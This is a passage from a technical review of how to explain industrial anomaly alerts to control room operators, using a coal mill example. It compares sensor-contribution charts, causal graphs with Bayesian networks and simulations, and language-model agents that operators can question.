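Percentages show little about how a measurement changed, so Westerhuis and colleagues recommended plotting the suspect variable next to its normal course, which they thought would help convince engineers and operators of the diagnosis. The plot shows whether the reading was too high or too low, and whether it drifted slowly or jumped. A sudden jump of +4 in the mill's pressure while nothing else changes might indicate a sensor fault. A slow rise in pressure while air flow falls is more consistent with the mill filling up.

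Their normal course was the average of past batches, which makes sense where a plant repeats the same recipe. A continuous unit has no such standard run, so the Boxberg dashboard draws the autoencoder's output as the expected trend. The autoencoder calculates this trend from the abnormal readings themselves, so the fault can shift it, a weakness the ratings wouldn't reveal. With the two thermometers, the expected value of +2 matched neither the true temperature nor the reading of a healthy sensor. An operator should treat the line as an approximation of normal, not as a target for the controls.

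Dix and colleagues classify the expected trend as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have had to be different. They note that it departs from the usual definition, the *smallest* change that would turn the model's answer from "anomaly" to "normal". Suppose the coal mill's alert threshold is a score of 20 and the expected values stay fixed. Lowering the pressure deviation from +4 to about +2.4 would reduce the score from 30 to 20. Returning the air flow completely to normal would reduce it only to 21, still enough for an alert. So if only one measurement may change, it has to be the pressure. The expected trend would instead show all five measurements at zero deviation.

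Finding the smallest change that would silence the alert, the true counterfactual, usually requires searching through many possible changes, whereas the expected trend is available as soon as the model has run. The true counterfactual could also mislead operators. A pressure deviation of +2.4 would silence the alert, but the mill could still be filling up.

### Retrieving similar events

Together, the errors per sensor also form a pattern, which Dix and colleagues call a fingerprint, and the software can compare it with earlier anomalies. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues thought that explanation by past cases looked better suited to process plants than methods such as SHAP and LIME, but they knew of no application to data from many sensors over time. The Boxberg dashboard applies it to such data. Its developers tried several clustering methods, which group anomalies with similar fingerprints.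 They got the best first results from a Gaussian mixture, which treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud of points, but wrote that this choice needed more analysis.

Suppose someone searches the mill's records, which contain two earlier events, one a severe blockage and the other a faulty pressure sensor.

| Event | Pressure | Air flow | Current | Temperature | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's alert | +4 | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
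| Severe blockage | +8 | −6 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Faulty pressure sensor | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the software compares alerts by the straight-line distance between their rows, today's alert is 5.5 from the blockage and 3.7 from the sensor fault. The software would then retrieve the sensor fault, and the operator might dismiss a real problem. If the software compares each sensor's share of the score instead, today's alert matches the blockage exactly, but this method would also match a tiny disturbance with a dangerous one. The operator therefore needs to see the old readings as well as the label "similar".

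Unlike an attribution, a good match can also lead to an account of what people did last time, if the logbook has one.

### Smearing across correlated sensors

Both PCA and autoencoders compress all the readings into a few numbers, so a fault in one sensor can produce errors in others. Westerhuis and colleagues called this smearing and showed it on an industrial batch process in which the heating jacket temperature, heating coil temperature and supply pressure are closely related. They built a model from 45 normal batches and then simulated a batch in which the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped. The coil temperature also showed an error, even though it had stayed normal.

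In 2008, Alcala and Qin proved in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* that a healthy sensor can get the largest contribution to SPE even when only one sensor is faulty. Suppose three measurements always satisfy 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 0 in normal running, and a PCA model has learned exactly that rule. The true values are all zero, but the third sensor reads 9. The model's errors are 2, 2 and 1, so the contributions, which are the squared errors, are 4, 4 and 1. Each healthy sensor gets 44% and the faulty one 11%. A bigger fault would give the same percentages.

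Alcala and Qin proposed a remedy, the reconstruction-based contribution. It measures how far the score would fall if the software adjusted one sensor's reading to the value that best fits the model. If only one sensor is faulty, and the fault is large enough to outweigh normal variation, no healthy sensor can rank above it. *Root-KGD* (2024), which builds on the method, says it suppresses smearing better than the traditional plot. But a healthy sensor can still tie with the faulty one. In the example with three sensors, adjusting any one of them would restore the rule, so all three get the same score. The two thermometers would also tie.

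The remedy doesn't remove smearing either. In a simulation with 15 variables, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports that reconstruction-based contributions identified the biased sensor but were also high for four others. Accuracy improved when the method included information about which variables belong together in the process. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found smearing in all three contribution methods they analysed, and showed that it tends to grow with the correlation between sensors. They also showed that the guarantee fails when two sensors are faulty at once. This is a serious limit because a blocked mill disturbs several measurements.

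Supporters of the first view can answer that smearing often does little harm, because correlated sensors are often on the same equipment. If the chart shifts some of the contribution between pressure and air flow on one mill, the field operator still goes to that mill. This is a good answer for a self-contained machine, but where pipes and control loops connect distant equipment, the chart may send someone to the wrong end of the unit. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise engineers to use contributions only when they can give the components a sound physical interpretation, which few could do for a large autoencoder.

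A display could also usefully show the order in which the sensors departed from normal. Westerhuis and colleagues warn that once the first large errors have appeared, the model no longer fits the process and later errors can't be trusted. They recommend calculating the errors as the data arrive and looking at the moment when the disturbance began. A ring chart that totals the errors over the whole anomaly mixes the early errors with the later ones.

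### Readings that could never occur

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered data, and Kotriwala and colleagues pointed out that altered process data may be impossible. A careless calculation might combine a full coal feed with the motor current of a stopped mill, or make the temperature of a heavy steel vessel jump for one second and return. The model wasn't trained on such data, so its scores may be arbitrary, and the explanation is partly based on them. Kotriwala and colleagues considered the effect on reliability unclear. They also cited evidence that LIME performs poorly on time series, probably because it fits a linear formula to so many data points.

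Filling in only likely values, as Takeishi does, reduces the problem, but the exact formula works for PCA and not for an autoencoder. A good range of likely values for a whole plant is also hard to find in the time an operator has. Contributions based on reconstruction errors are an older and cruder method, but they avoid the problem because they use only the readings that arrived. This is a strong reason to prefer them for urgent alerts.

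A University of Bristol project described in Communications of the ACM nevertheless applied SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods to two detectors, using data from a water-treatment testbed. Together, the detectors flagged all but one of 41 attacks. Integrated gradients, one of the explanation methods, didn't work with one of the detectors because it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. A plant that replaces its detector may therefore also have to replace its explanation method and retrain operators to read the new explanations.

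### From a ranking to an action

Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* that data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME results, but factory-floor workers can rarely act on them. Their main example is a system that estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors, but the dashboard didn't show anyone what to change at the workstation. Pereira and colleagues would prefer a direct instruction, such as lowering a workbench to reduce overhead reaching.

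This claim is based on a survey of the literature and wasn't tested on operators. A control room operator is also better placed than the workers in the paper's example, because someone who runs mills understands "pressure high, air flow low" and has controls for both coal and air. Still, the coal mill example supports the claim. Cutting the coal feed might let the mill clear, yet coal feed has a share of 0%. The feed may match what the model expects and still be too much for a mill that is grinding unusually hard coal. An operator who treats the ranking as a list of things to correct would start with the pressure, which has no valve of its own, and might never get to the feed.

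A defender of the first view would reply that a detector trained on normal operation hasn't learned how to fix faults, so any instruction it gave would be a guess. Engineers can add instructions, but only for patterns they have already investigated. Leaving the advice to engineers keeps the explanation fast and ensures that the advice comes from people who can be held accountable for it.

If an overfilled mill and a slipped damper produce the same five deviations, they also produce the same contributions and fingerprint, so a better calculation won't tell them apart either. That requires knowing how coal, air and equipment affect one another, or sending someone to check the damper.

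## Second view: trace the cause through the process

A chart of sensor contributions shows which readings the detector flagged as unusual. Supporters of the second view say that operators need an explanation of the plant rather than the detector. The operator has to cut a feed, change a setpoint or send someone outside, and the action helps only if it addresses the cause of the unusual readings.

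The EXPLAIN project's guidebook partly supports this view. It warns that feature importance often relies on correlations, while operators think about which process parameter affects which. But the warning comes from the project's forecasting work, and the Boxberg operators preferred sensor contributions for anomaly alerts. Both findings can be true, because experienced operators can supply the causes from memory, which new operators can't do. Even experienced operators may struggle when the fault began in a part of the plant that the chart doesn't show.

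In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution methods such as SHAP can miss an anomaly in the relationship between a pump and a pressure sensor, because they mostly score sensors and actuators one at a time. Their alternative adds a weight for every pair of components. But these weights have no direction, so they can't show whether the pump disturbed the pressure or the other way round.

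### Two ways to fill a coal mill

In the coal mill example, the right response depends on that direction. *Detection of Malfunctions and Abnormal Working Conditions of a Coal Mill* (Kurek, Wojdan and colleagues, 2018) describes how dampers mix hot and cold air to control the temperature and flow of the air that carries the powder out. Coal builds up whenever more comes in than the air takes out, and the cause can be either the coal or the air.

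| | Wet coal | Slipped air damper |
|---|---|---|
| First | Damp coal is hard to grind and lift, so it collects in the mill and the differential pressure rises. | Air flow falls. Differential pressure stays level or dips, because less air is flowing. |
| Next | The collected coal chokes the air flow. | The weaker air stream leaves coal behind, so differential pressure and motor current rise. |
| In the end | Pressure +4, air flow −3, current +2, temperature −1, feed 0 | The same five deviations |
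| Response | Cut the coal feed and dry the coal with hotter air. | Cut the coal feed and send someone to free the damper. |

These sequences are simplified, but they show why a snapshot isn't enough. The control system causes part of the delay in the wet-coal case. As the coal starts to resist the air, the controller opens the damper further and holds the flow at its setpoint. The flow falls only once the damper is fully open.

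When a damper slips, the air flow drops first. According to Power Magazine, raw coal begins to spill out of a mill when the air around its throat moves more slowly than 7,000 feet per minute, or about 36 metres per second. The operator might check the damper's position on the screen, but *Pulverized Fuel System Fires PSB 16*, a bulletin from the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, warns that damper position indicators don't prove a loss of air flow and recommends using a flow meter or the differential pressure instead. At Milford Haven, people trusted a similar indicator on the control system, which wrongly showed a stuck valve as open.

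### Causal graphs from drawings and experience

A causal graph records this kind of knowledge in a form that software can search. Engineers start from the piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows where each pipe leads and which sensor controls each valve. They draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects directly. In a signed directed graph, each arrow also has a plus if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions.

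| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Damper opening | Air flow | + |
| Coal feed | Coal in the mill | + |
| Coal moisture | Coal in the mill | + |
| Air flow | Coal in the mill | − |
| Coal in the mill | Air flow | − |
| Coal in the mill | Differential pressure | + |
| Air flow | Differential pressure | + |
| Coal in the mill | Motor current | + |
| Air flow | Outlet temperature | + |

To trace a disturbance, the software starts at an abnormal reading and follows the arrows backwards, keeping an arrow only if the signs agree. In one example, the differential pressure is high. Low air flow would reduce it, so the software drops that arrow and keeps the one from the coal in the mill. No sensor measures this coal directly, but more feed, wetter coal or less air could have increased it. The feed is at its expected value, which leaves moisture and air flow. Low air flow leads back either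 to the damper or to the coal in the mill, which forms a loop.

The search leaves two possible causes of the alert, wet coal and the damper, and neither is among the five measurements. The order of events distinguishes them. If pressure rose while air flow was still normal, a shortage of air can't have started the build-up. If air flow fell while pressure was still normal, there was probably too little coal in the mill to block the air.

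Signs alone can't predict every outcome. A slipped damper lowers the pressure directly, by reducing the flow, and raises it indirectly, by letting coal collect. The graph contains both paths but doesn't show which effect is stronger or how long each takes.

A multilevel flow model describes the plant by the purpose of its parts. Engineers represent each stretch of the process as flows of mass or energy, using functions such as source, transport, storage and sink. They then link these functions to the goals they serve. In the coal example, the feeder is the source, the mill provides storage, the air provides transport, and the burners are the sink. The fan and the damper make the transport possible. If the transport weakens, the software can infer that coal will accumulate in the mill and run short at the burners. The operator therefore learns where the trouble started and which goal is at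 risk.

Maintenance departments already have much of the knowledge needed for such models. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, publishes a form for recording a mill fault, the other faults that can cause it, the faults it can cause, and possible remedies. Enough completed forms would provide a causal graph of faults with possible remedies for each.

### Causal graphs from plant data

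Drawing a graph by hand takes time, so researchers also try to learn the arrows from records. The most common test is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Variable x "Granger-causes" y if the past of x helps to predict y beyond what the past of y already does. The software fits two models:

y_t = Σ a_k y_{t−k} + e_t

y_t = Σ a′_k y_{t−k} + Σ b_k x_{t−k} + u_t

It then compares the variance of the prediction errors:

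G = ln [ var(e) / var(u) ]

A value of zero means that past values of x do not improve the prediction. If including past air flow reduced the error variance for differential pressure from 4 to 1, G would be ln 4, or about 1.4. Because the test uses the past of one variable to predict another, it gives a direction. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) contrasts this with correlation, which captures only simultaneous activity.

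Transfer entropy also measures how much the past of x helps to predict y, but it doesn't assume that the relationship is a straight line. With y′ as the next value of y, and looking back only one step,

T = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

where the sum covers all combinations of values. The fraction compares the probability of the next value when x is known with its probability when x is not. *Data-driven root-cause analysis for distributed system anomalies* (2016) cites a proof that the two measures are equivalent for variables that follow bell curves. In the example above, the transfer entropy would be exactly one bit.

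Neither measure establishes a cause in the engineer's sense. Suppose the boiler's load demand drives both the air and the coal, and the air responds 20 seconds sooner. Past air flow would then predict the coal feed, and the software might draw an arrow from air to coal even though the air doesn't drive the coal. The software could also miss real links if it looked back only one minute. In the mill that Kurek and colleagues studied at Rybnik in Poland, motor current correlated best with feeder speed two and a half minutes earlier. For outlet temperature, many variables correlated best at a delay of five minutes, the longest they tested, so the true delay may be longer.

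### From symptoms to faults and actions

A graph of arrows lists possible causes, and a Bayesian network adds probabilities so that they can be ranked. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of the plant. The software enters the sensor readings and updates the probability of each fault.

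Suppose wet coal causes this pattern twice as often as a slipped damper, and no other fault is possible. The five deviations fit both faults equally well, so the probabilities stay at 67% for wet coal and 33% for a slipped damper. The trend then shows that air flow fell first. If that happens in 10% of wet-coal cases and 80% of damper cases, the probability of a slipped damper rises to 80%.

An influence diagram adds the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome. The software calculates the expected utility of an action a by weighting its value under each fault h by the probability of that fault given the evidence ε:

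EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) P(h | ε)

In the mill, with invented losses (negative utilities), the result might look like this.

| Action, besides cutting the feed | Loss if coal is wet | Loss if damper slipped | Expected loss before the order is known | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry the coal with hotter air | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Send someone to the damper | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The order of events changes the recommendation. Operators and engineers can also inspect and dispute every number behind it, which they can't do with the weights of an autoencoder. But someone has to choose these numbers, and a plant may have had too few faults to support them.

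In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a dynamic influence diagram for a simulated formaldehyde plant. They based much of it on physical equations such as the gas law. The diagram repeats the same network for ten one-minute steps, so the software can warn of a critical event up to ten minutes ahead and recommend an action. This gives operators much of the information about the consequence, the time available and the response that the Boxberg dashboard left out.

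The same network can detect faults through what the paper calls conflict analysis. The software compares the probability of each observation separately with their probability together:

conf = log [ P(ε₁) P(ε₂) … / P(ε₁, ε₂, …) ]

Suppose high pressure and low air flow each occur 5% of the time. If they were independent, they would coincide 0.25% of the time, but in the mill's network they coincide only 0.05%. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 5, and because its logarithm is positive, the software flags a conflict. It then adds each known fault to the evidence to see whether the conflict disappears. If a blockage is present 0.1% of the time and all three occur together 0.04% of the time, the logarithm drops to about −5, so a blockage would explain the readings. If no listed fault resolved the conflict, the agent could at least tell the operator that the cause was not on its list.

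*Intelligent Soft Sensing, Detection and Diagnosis of Faults* (Agrawal, 2018), a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, is the closest real counterpart to the coal mill example. Agrawal modelled a mill's mass and heat balances and compared the results with measurements. Rules drawn from the literature and experienced operators turned the differences into indicators of choking, coal shortage and fire. Bayesian networks then ranked the likely root causes, because the corrective action depends on the cause. Agrawal used 47 fault cases and 150 normal days from two Indian power plants and called the results promising. This is a better test than simulation alone, although the software ran on recorded data rather than in a live control room.

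### Testing a suspected cause by simulation

A physical model lets engineers test a diagnosis before anyone acts on it. They simulate the mill with wet coal, then with a slipped damper, and compare both results with the trends. If the model runs alongside the plant using its live data, engineers usually call it a digital twin.

Suppose both simulations reproduce the final five deviations exactly. Ten minutes earlier, the real pressure deviation was 0 and the real air flow deviation was −2. The wet-coal simulation gives +2 and 0, a total squared error of 8. The damper simulation gives −0.5 and −2, a total squared error of 0.25. The damper is the better explanation, and the operator can see why by comparing the real pressure and air flow curves with those from each simulation.

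Simulation also helps with the shortage of recorded faults. Hu, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling of Coal Mill System Used for Fault Simulation*, attribute misjudgements by data-driven methods to this shortage. They built a dynamic mill model that can simulate an interrupted coal supply, a blockage and self-ignition. The model's average errors on six variables ranged from 0.4% to 2.5%. A model that is accurate in normal running may still be inaccurate during a blockage, when coal may behave in ways the equations leave out.

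Even a small physical model can expose a fault early. EPRI recommends blowing air through the empty mill about once a year and plotting the differential pressure against the air flow. Any pressure above this curve in later operation comes from coal in the mill. If a damper slips, the pressure may look normal by itself but already be too high for the reduced air flow. Agrawal's model also estimates the coal's moisture continuously, whereas the plants relied on one laboratory test a day. A sudden rise in moisture would make wet coal the more likely cause.

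A digital twin that follows the plant too closely will reproduce a fault as normal behavior. For this reason, Kurek and colleagues rejected models that predict a reading from its own recent values.

### Cost, upkeep and feedback

Critics of the second view object first to the work involved. A unit with 300 signals has 89,700 possible arrows between pairs, and someone has to decide which are real. CACTUS's *Predictive Maintenance and Root Cause Analysis of Faults* (2021), from a university laboratory, says that causal graphs often have so many levels that they are very difficult to build and query. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model their whole simulated plant within the project, so for one of their three scenarios they modeled only the relevant part. They also knew of few reported industrial applications of Bayesian networks.

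The usual approach is to model one machine at a time and reuse the model. The Rybnik boiler has six mills, and one network could serve as a template for all of them. *Applications of object-oriented Bayesian networks for condition monitoring* (Weidl and Madsen, 2005) applied networks made from such reusable parts to continuous processes. This seems reasonable for mills and pumps, but tracing faults that spread between machines still requires a wider graph.

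Graphs also go out of date. If engineers add a bypass pipe but forget to add its arrow to the graph, the software may trace every later disturbance along the old route. Learned detectors also go out of date, because a modified plant no longer matches their training data. Kurek and colleagues recommend retraining their model on at least two months of new data after a renovation. Agrawal's software checks for slow drift, such as wear, and updates the model when it finds any. Neither measure would add a missing arrow to a causal graph, so a plant that uses such a graph needs to include updating it in the paperwork for every modification.

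Feedback is a harder problem because it can hide the origin of a fault. When a controller holds the air flow steady, the symptom shows up at the damper instead of in the flow. In the mill, coal blocks the air, and weak air flow leaves more coal behind, so each soon looks like the cause of the other. Chemical plants also have recycle streams, which return unreacted material to an earlier stage and can carry a disturbance back to where it began. *Bayesian Network Based Causal Map Generation and Root Cause Identification* lists the corrective actions of control systems among the main difficulties of finding a root cause.

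An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop. A dynamic network avoids this problem by having the coal in the mill at one minute affect the air flow at the next, which turns the loop into a chain. According to the survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), researchers also use Granger causality and transfer entropy to follow oscillations through control loops. These methods work best when the records include the start of the disturbance. An operator who opens the display an hour later may see only variables that have been affecting each other since then.

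### Combining graphs with learned detectors

Many researchers now try to combine the sensitivity of a learned detector with a causal graph for diagnosis. In an earlier example, Mallick used principal component analysis to detect faults early, then passed its results to a Bayesian network because the analysis alone diagnosed faults poorly. Recent work often puts the graph inside the detector, so each sensor's estimate draws mainly on the sensors connected to it.

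Much depends on where the graph comes from. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares several ways of learning one on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used as a benchmark. With 52 variables, correlation and transfer entropy both did poorly at recovering the causal links known from process knowledge. The paper's own algorithm produced a graph consistent with the process, and its detector was the most reliable of those compared. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the graph only because others had already worked out the correct one, which won't be the case in a plant that needs an algorithm to find its graph.

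A good detector can also learn a graph that doesn't match the plant. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) applied a network with "attention" to the same process. Attention uses learned weights to set how much each sensor's estimate draws on the other sensors. The network was trained to reproduce the readings, and the weights it learned differed from the plant's physical connections. The paper therefore recommends building the graph from physics. If a display presented these weights to an operator as a map of causes, it would have the same weakness as attribution, because the weights show which sensors the model relies on, not what caused the fault.

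In another test on Tennessee Eastman, *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) trained a detector with and without a causal graph. The version with the graph consistently learned faster. Faster learning would save engineers time, but it doesn't show that the alerts identify causes any better.

Engineers often know part of the graph, so it is attractive to combine drawings with data. The 2023 survey describes using knowledge of energy and information flows to remove false links found by an algorithm. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a method that accepts a partly known graph and also allows for causes that no sensor measures, such as the moisture of the coal or a damper with a misleading indicator. In tests on a laboratory apparatus where the true cause was hidden, their method recovered the exact set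 of root causes more often than its competitors. They also tested it on simulated data and two software systems, but not on a process plant with control loops and recycle streams.

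## Third view: let the operator question the agent

Operators often know about causes that no sensor measures. The shift running the coal mill may have watched rain fall on the coal pile all night, while the software has to infer moisture from pressure and air flow. Supporters of the third view want the agent to use such knowledge, so they treat an explanation as communication between members of a team. The agent should report what it is trying to do, why it suspects a cause, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. The operator should be able to question or correct any of this.

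### The agent as a member of the team

The idea is older than language models. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues described what automation would need to be a "team player". People who work well together can predict what the others will do and can redirect each other when plans change. Both depend on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that team members share and know they share. A shift team renews its common ground at every handover. If the outgoing operator mentions that an air damper keeps sticking, "the damper again" is enough explanation two hours later for anyone who was at the handover, but not for someone who missed it. Common ground can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did when Swedish operators assumed that a model that only made forecasts was also adjusting the process.

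Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of agent transparency, based on the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving the current state, understanding it and predicting how it will change. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a user interface that shows an operator the robot's goals and state, its reasoning and its projections. For the coal mill, the levels might look like this:

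| Level | What the agent reports | Coal mill example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal, current state and actions | The agent is looking for the cause of a high anomaly score. It has changed nothing. |
| 2 | reasoning | Air flow fell before differential pressure rose, which suggests the damper. |
| 3 | projection and uncertainty | The mill may block. The damper is the likelier cause, at 80%. |

The Boxberg dashboard left out nearly everything on the third level. But the model comes from work on supervising robots, and only experiments can show whether control room operators decide better with all three levels.

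An operator may also want to know how the agent reached its conclusion. Pat Langley and colleagues named an agent's ability to explain this "explainable agency". Sado and colleagues write that an agent should be able to explain the choices it made while planning, the alternatives it considered, what it did and why, and how it adapted when events didn't go to plan. For an advisory agent, the plan is a diagnosis and the actions are searches and checks. In the mill example, a good explanation would be that the agent considered wet coal, a slipped damper and a faulty pressure sensor, and ruled out the sensor fault because the motor current had risen too.

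Some older agents can produce such an account from records. They choose actions based on explicitly stored goals and conclusions about the world, and their software logs each one. When someone asks for a reason, the software looks up the entries behind the action. A language model keeps no comparable record of its reasoning. If an operator asks why it suspects the damper, it generates a new answer, which may not match the process that produced the first. The log of its searches and tool results is more reliable, because ordinary software writes it.

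Sado and colleagues also describe agents that keep comparing what they predicted with what they observe. When the two differ, the agent looks for a hidden factor that would explain the difference and may set itself a new goal. Researchers implemented one such agent, ARTUE, in a simulated world. The same approach would suit the mill. If the operator cuts the coal feed and the differential pressure keeps rising, the agent should report that it had predicted a fall based on its diagnosis, and then reconsider that diagnosis.

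Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this rather than that?" An operator who asks about the damper probably wants to know why the cause is the damper rather than wet coal. A good answer explains how the two causes differ and leaves out what they have in common.

Operators' wishes partly support the team model. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five operators at a pulp mill, drawing on Miller's work. The operators wanted brief, direct exchanges, much like those with a colleague but without the need for tact. One suggested that the system ask a counter-question or propose something else to do. Another expected the two sides to "agree on a way forward". These are hopes for a future system, and the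 only AI tool with a feedback feature that they had used had been unsuccessful.

The EXPLAIN project's guidebook also concludes that explaining is a social act. However, its evidence comes from dashboards, and it leaves language models largely unexplored because they were less advanced when the project began.

### Where an explanation can fail

The agent has to generate an explanation and communicate it, and the operator has to receive it. Each of these three stages can fail even when the other two work.

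The agent may generate the wrong explanation because it lacks data, picks the wrong cause or gives reasons that had nothing to do with its conclusion. Engineers can test for some of this with recorded faults whose causes they know. A correct finding may still fail to get through to the operator because it arrives too late, appears on a screen nobody is watching, or uses a sensor code that a new field operator can't read. The operator may also misread it, as some of the Swedish operators did with the uncertainty band. Researchers can test for this by asking operators what a message means and what they would do next.

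In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) separate explainability from interpretability in a similar way. They define explainability as giving a particular audience insights that meet a need, and interpretability as how far those insights make sense given that audience's knowledge. Their review sorted 58 papers by the challenges they raised. It listed only two under time constraints and two under communicating uncertainty, though both problems matter a great deal in a control room.

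According to the EXPLAIN guidebook, operators often see the model and its explanation as one thing. They could therefore judge a detector by how clear its chart is rather than by how well it works.

*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework in which designers start from the user's work and then decide what to explain, why, how and when. It recommends giving people only what their task requires, to avoid overloading them. The framework comes from a case study in aircraft maintenance and doesn't cover how explanations affect users, but the four questions are also useful for alerts.

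When an alert arrives, the operator needs the main finding and something to check. The agent can give its reasons when someone asks for them, and the full account after the event, when engineers and the next shift will want it. The Boxberg operators likewise preferred to open their dashboard when they needed it rather than have it always on display.

The channel depends on what the agent has to convey. A screen is best for comparing trends, since an operator can tell which of two curves moved first more quickly by looking than by reading a description. Text suits the suspected cause and the proposed action, and it leaves a record. Speech helps a field operator whose hands are full, but machinery can drown it out, and in the control room it competes with radios and alarms. According to the guidebook, explanations inside the process display are easier to relate to the plant. A separate display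 can reduce confusion but may compete for the operator's attention.

The agent should leave out sensors that played no part in its conclusion, the details of its search, and any estimate of time to failure that isn't based on a model. It should always state any serious alternative cause, what important data is missing, and whether it has changed anything. Dropping the 20% chance of wet coal would shorten the mill message, but the operator would no longer know what else to check.

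### How a language-model agent handles an alert

A language model can't look up a pressure trend by itself. It writes a structured request, and ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model may repeat this several times before it writes its answer. In *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management*, NVIDIA, which supplies the models and software involved, describes an agent of this kind. With the coal mill's anomaly alert in place of an alarm, it would work roughly as follows:

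1. **Take the alert.** The agent receives the name of the mill, its recent readings and the anomaly score.
2. **Retrieve history.** It queries databases for earlier alarms, trends and maintenance work. The model can turn a question such as "Which alarms were common on these mills last month?" into a database query.
3. **Retrieve procedures.** It searches manuals, site instructions and old repair tickets for passages related to the alert.
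4. **Call diagnostic tools.** Separate programs check whether a sensor is faulty, look for outliers or make a forecast. For the mill, one could find which reading changed first, and a Bayesian network could calculate the probability of each cause.
5. **Write the result.** The model combines the findings into an observation, a suspected cause, a remedy and a recommended action, with a trace of the evidence.
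6. **Check the result.** The software compares the recommendation with site policy and a confidence threshold.

NVIDIA wants all this to take seconds, because someone is waiting for the answer. It publishes no measurements of how often the suspected cause is right.

The design's final check needs care in a hazardous plant. If confidence is high and the recommendation complies with policy, the agent marks it for automatic dispatch, and a technician reviews only the rest. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence would then bypass the person most likely to catch it. An advisory agent should instead send every recommendation to a person.

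The second is the agent's memory, which includes its own past remedies. If the agent once wrongly identified the damper as the cause and nobody corrected the ticket, it may later retrieve that ticket as evidence. Each ticket should therefore record both the agent's suspected cause and what the field operator found.

A more cautious design uses fixed rules to raise alarms and a language model to answer operators' questions. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, installed on the cleaning system of a beverage plant. The rules assess each cleaning stage, and the language model answers questions about the same data. The answers can reveal slow changes that no alarm catches. For example, a flow 10% below its best value is acceptable in one run, but if it recurs over several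 runs, the pump may be wearing out.

The system monitored 24 runs over six months. The researchers chose three for analysis because they ranged from normal running to several simultaneous problems. In the samples they audited, the median error in the numbers the model quoted was below 3%. That is encouraging, but a median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and a model can quote every number correctly and still misidentify the faulty part. The division of labour between the language model and the rule-based alarms is the more useful result for high-risk plants, because the alarms should still work if the model fails.

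### A template and a language-model message

The Boxberg dashboard's text summary used a fixed template. For the coal mill, a similar template might produce this:

> Mill 2 has a very high anomaly score of 30, above the alert threshold of 20. The main contributions to the score are differential pressure (53%), air flow (30%) and motor current (13%). There are no related alarms and two similar past cases.

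A language-model agent with the diagnostic tools described above might write this:

> Mill 2 is probably filling with coal, although no reading has crossed its alarm limit. The suspected cause is an air damper that has slipped partly shut (80%), and the alternative is wet coal (20%). The evidence is that air flow was already low ten minutes ago, while differential pressure was normal. Pressure and motor current rose later, and coal feed is as expected. The agent proposes cutting the coal feed and sending a field operator to check the damper. It has changed nothing, and it does not know how long it will take for the mill to block.

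If the second message is correct, it is much more useful than the template, because it covers most of the operator's eight questions and the template covers few. But engineers can check every sentence a template can produce before they install it, and the same data always gives the same text. A language model may word its answer differently each time, leave out a fact or add one that no tool returned. The 80% should come from the Bayesian network, because a percentage that the language model made up would look the same.

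Engineers can combine the two approaches. A template can insert the numbers directly from the tools, while the language model writes only the sentences that connect them. Each sentence can also link to the trend or procedure it is based on.

The operator might now ask why the agent suspects the damper rather than wet coal. A good answer would be: "Wet coal would have raised the differential pressure first, because the controller would have held the air flow steady. Here the air flow fell first. If the damper is in the correct position, this diagnosis is probably wrong." The answer leaves out the five current deviations because they fit both causes. It also lets the operator test the diagnosis by checking the damper's position.

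Operators can also ask questions through a graph instead of in words. Hashmati and colleagues worked with pulp mill operators to design a graph that forecasts the Kappa number 90 minutes ahead. An operator can drag a planned adjustment or an outside influence, such as moisture, onto it and see how the forecast changes. Three operators tried a clickable mock-up in made-up scenarios and liked the idea. One said that "today we guess a lot". A similar graph for the coal mill could show the effect of cutting the coal feed, provided the model behind it still works when the mill is nearly blocked.

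### The assistants companies announced in 2026

Honeywell (2026) launched its Experion Operations Assistant commercially in March 2026. The company says the product captures site-specific knowledge and uses language models to analyse it in real time and warn operators of developing problems. In pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell says, predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded.

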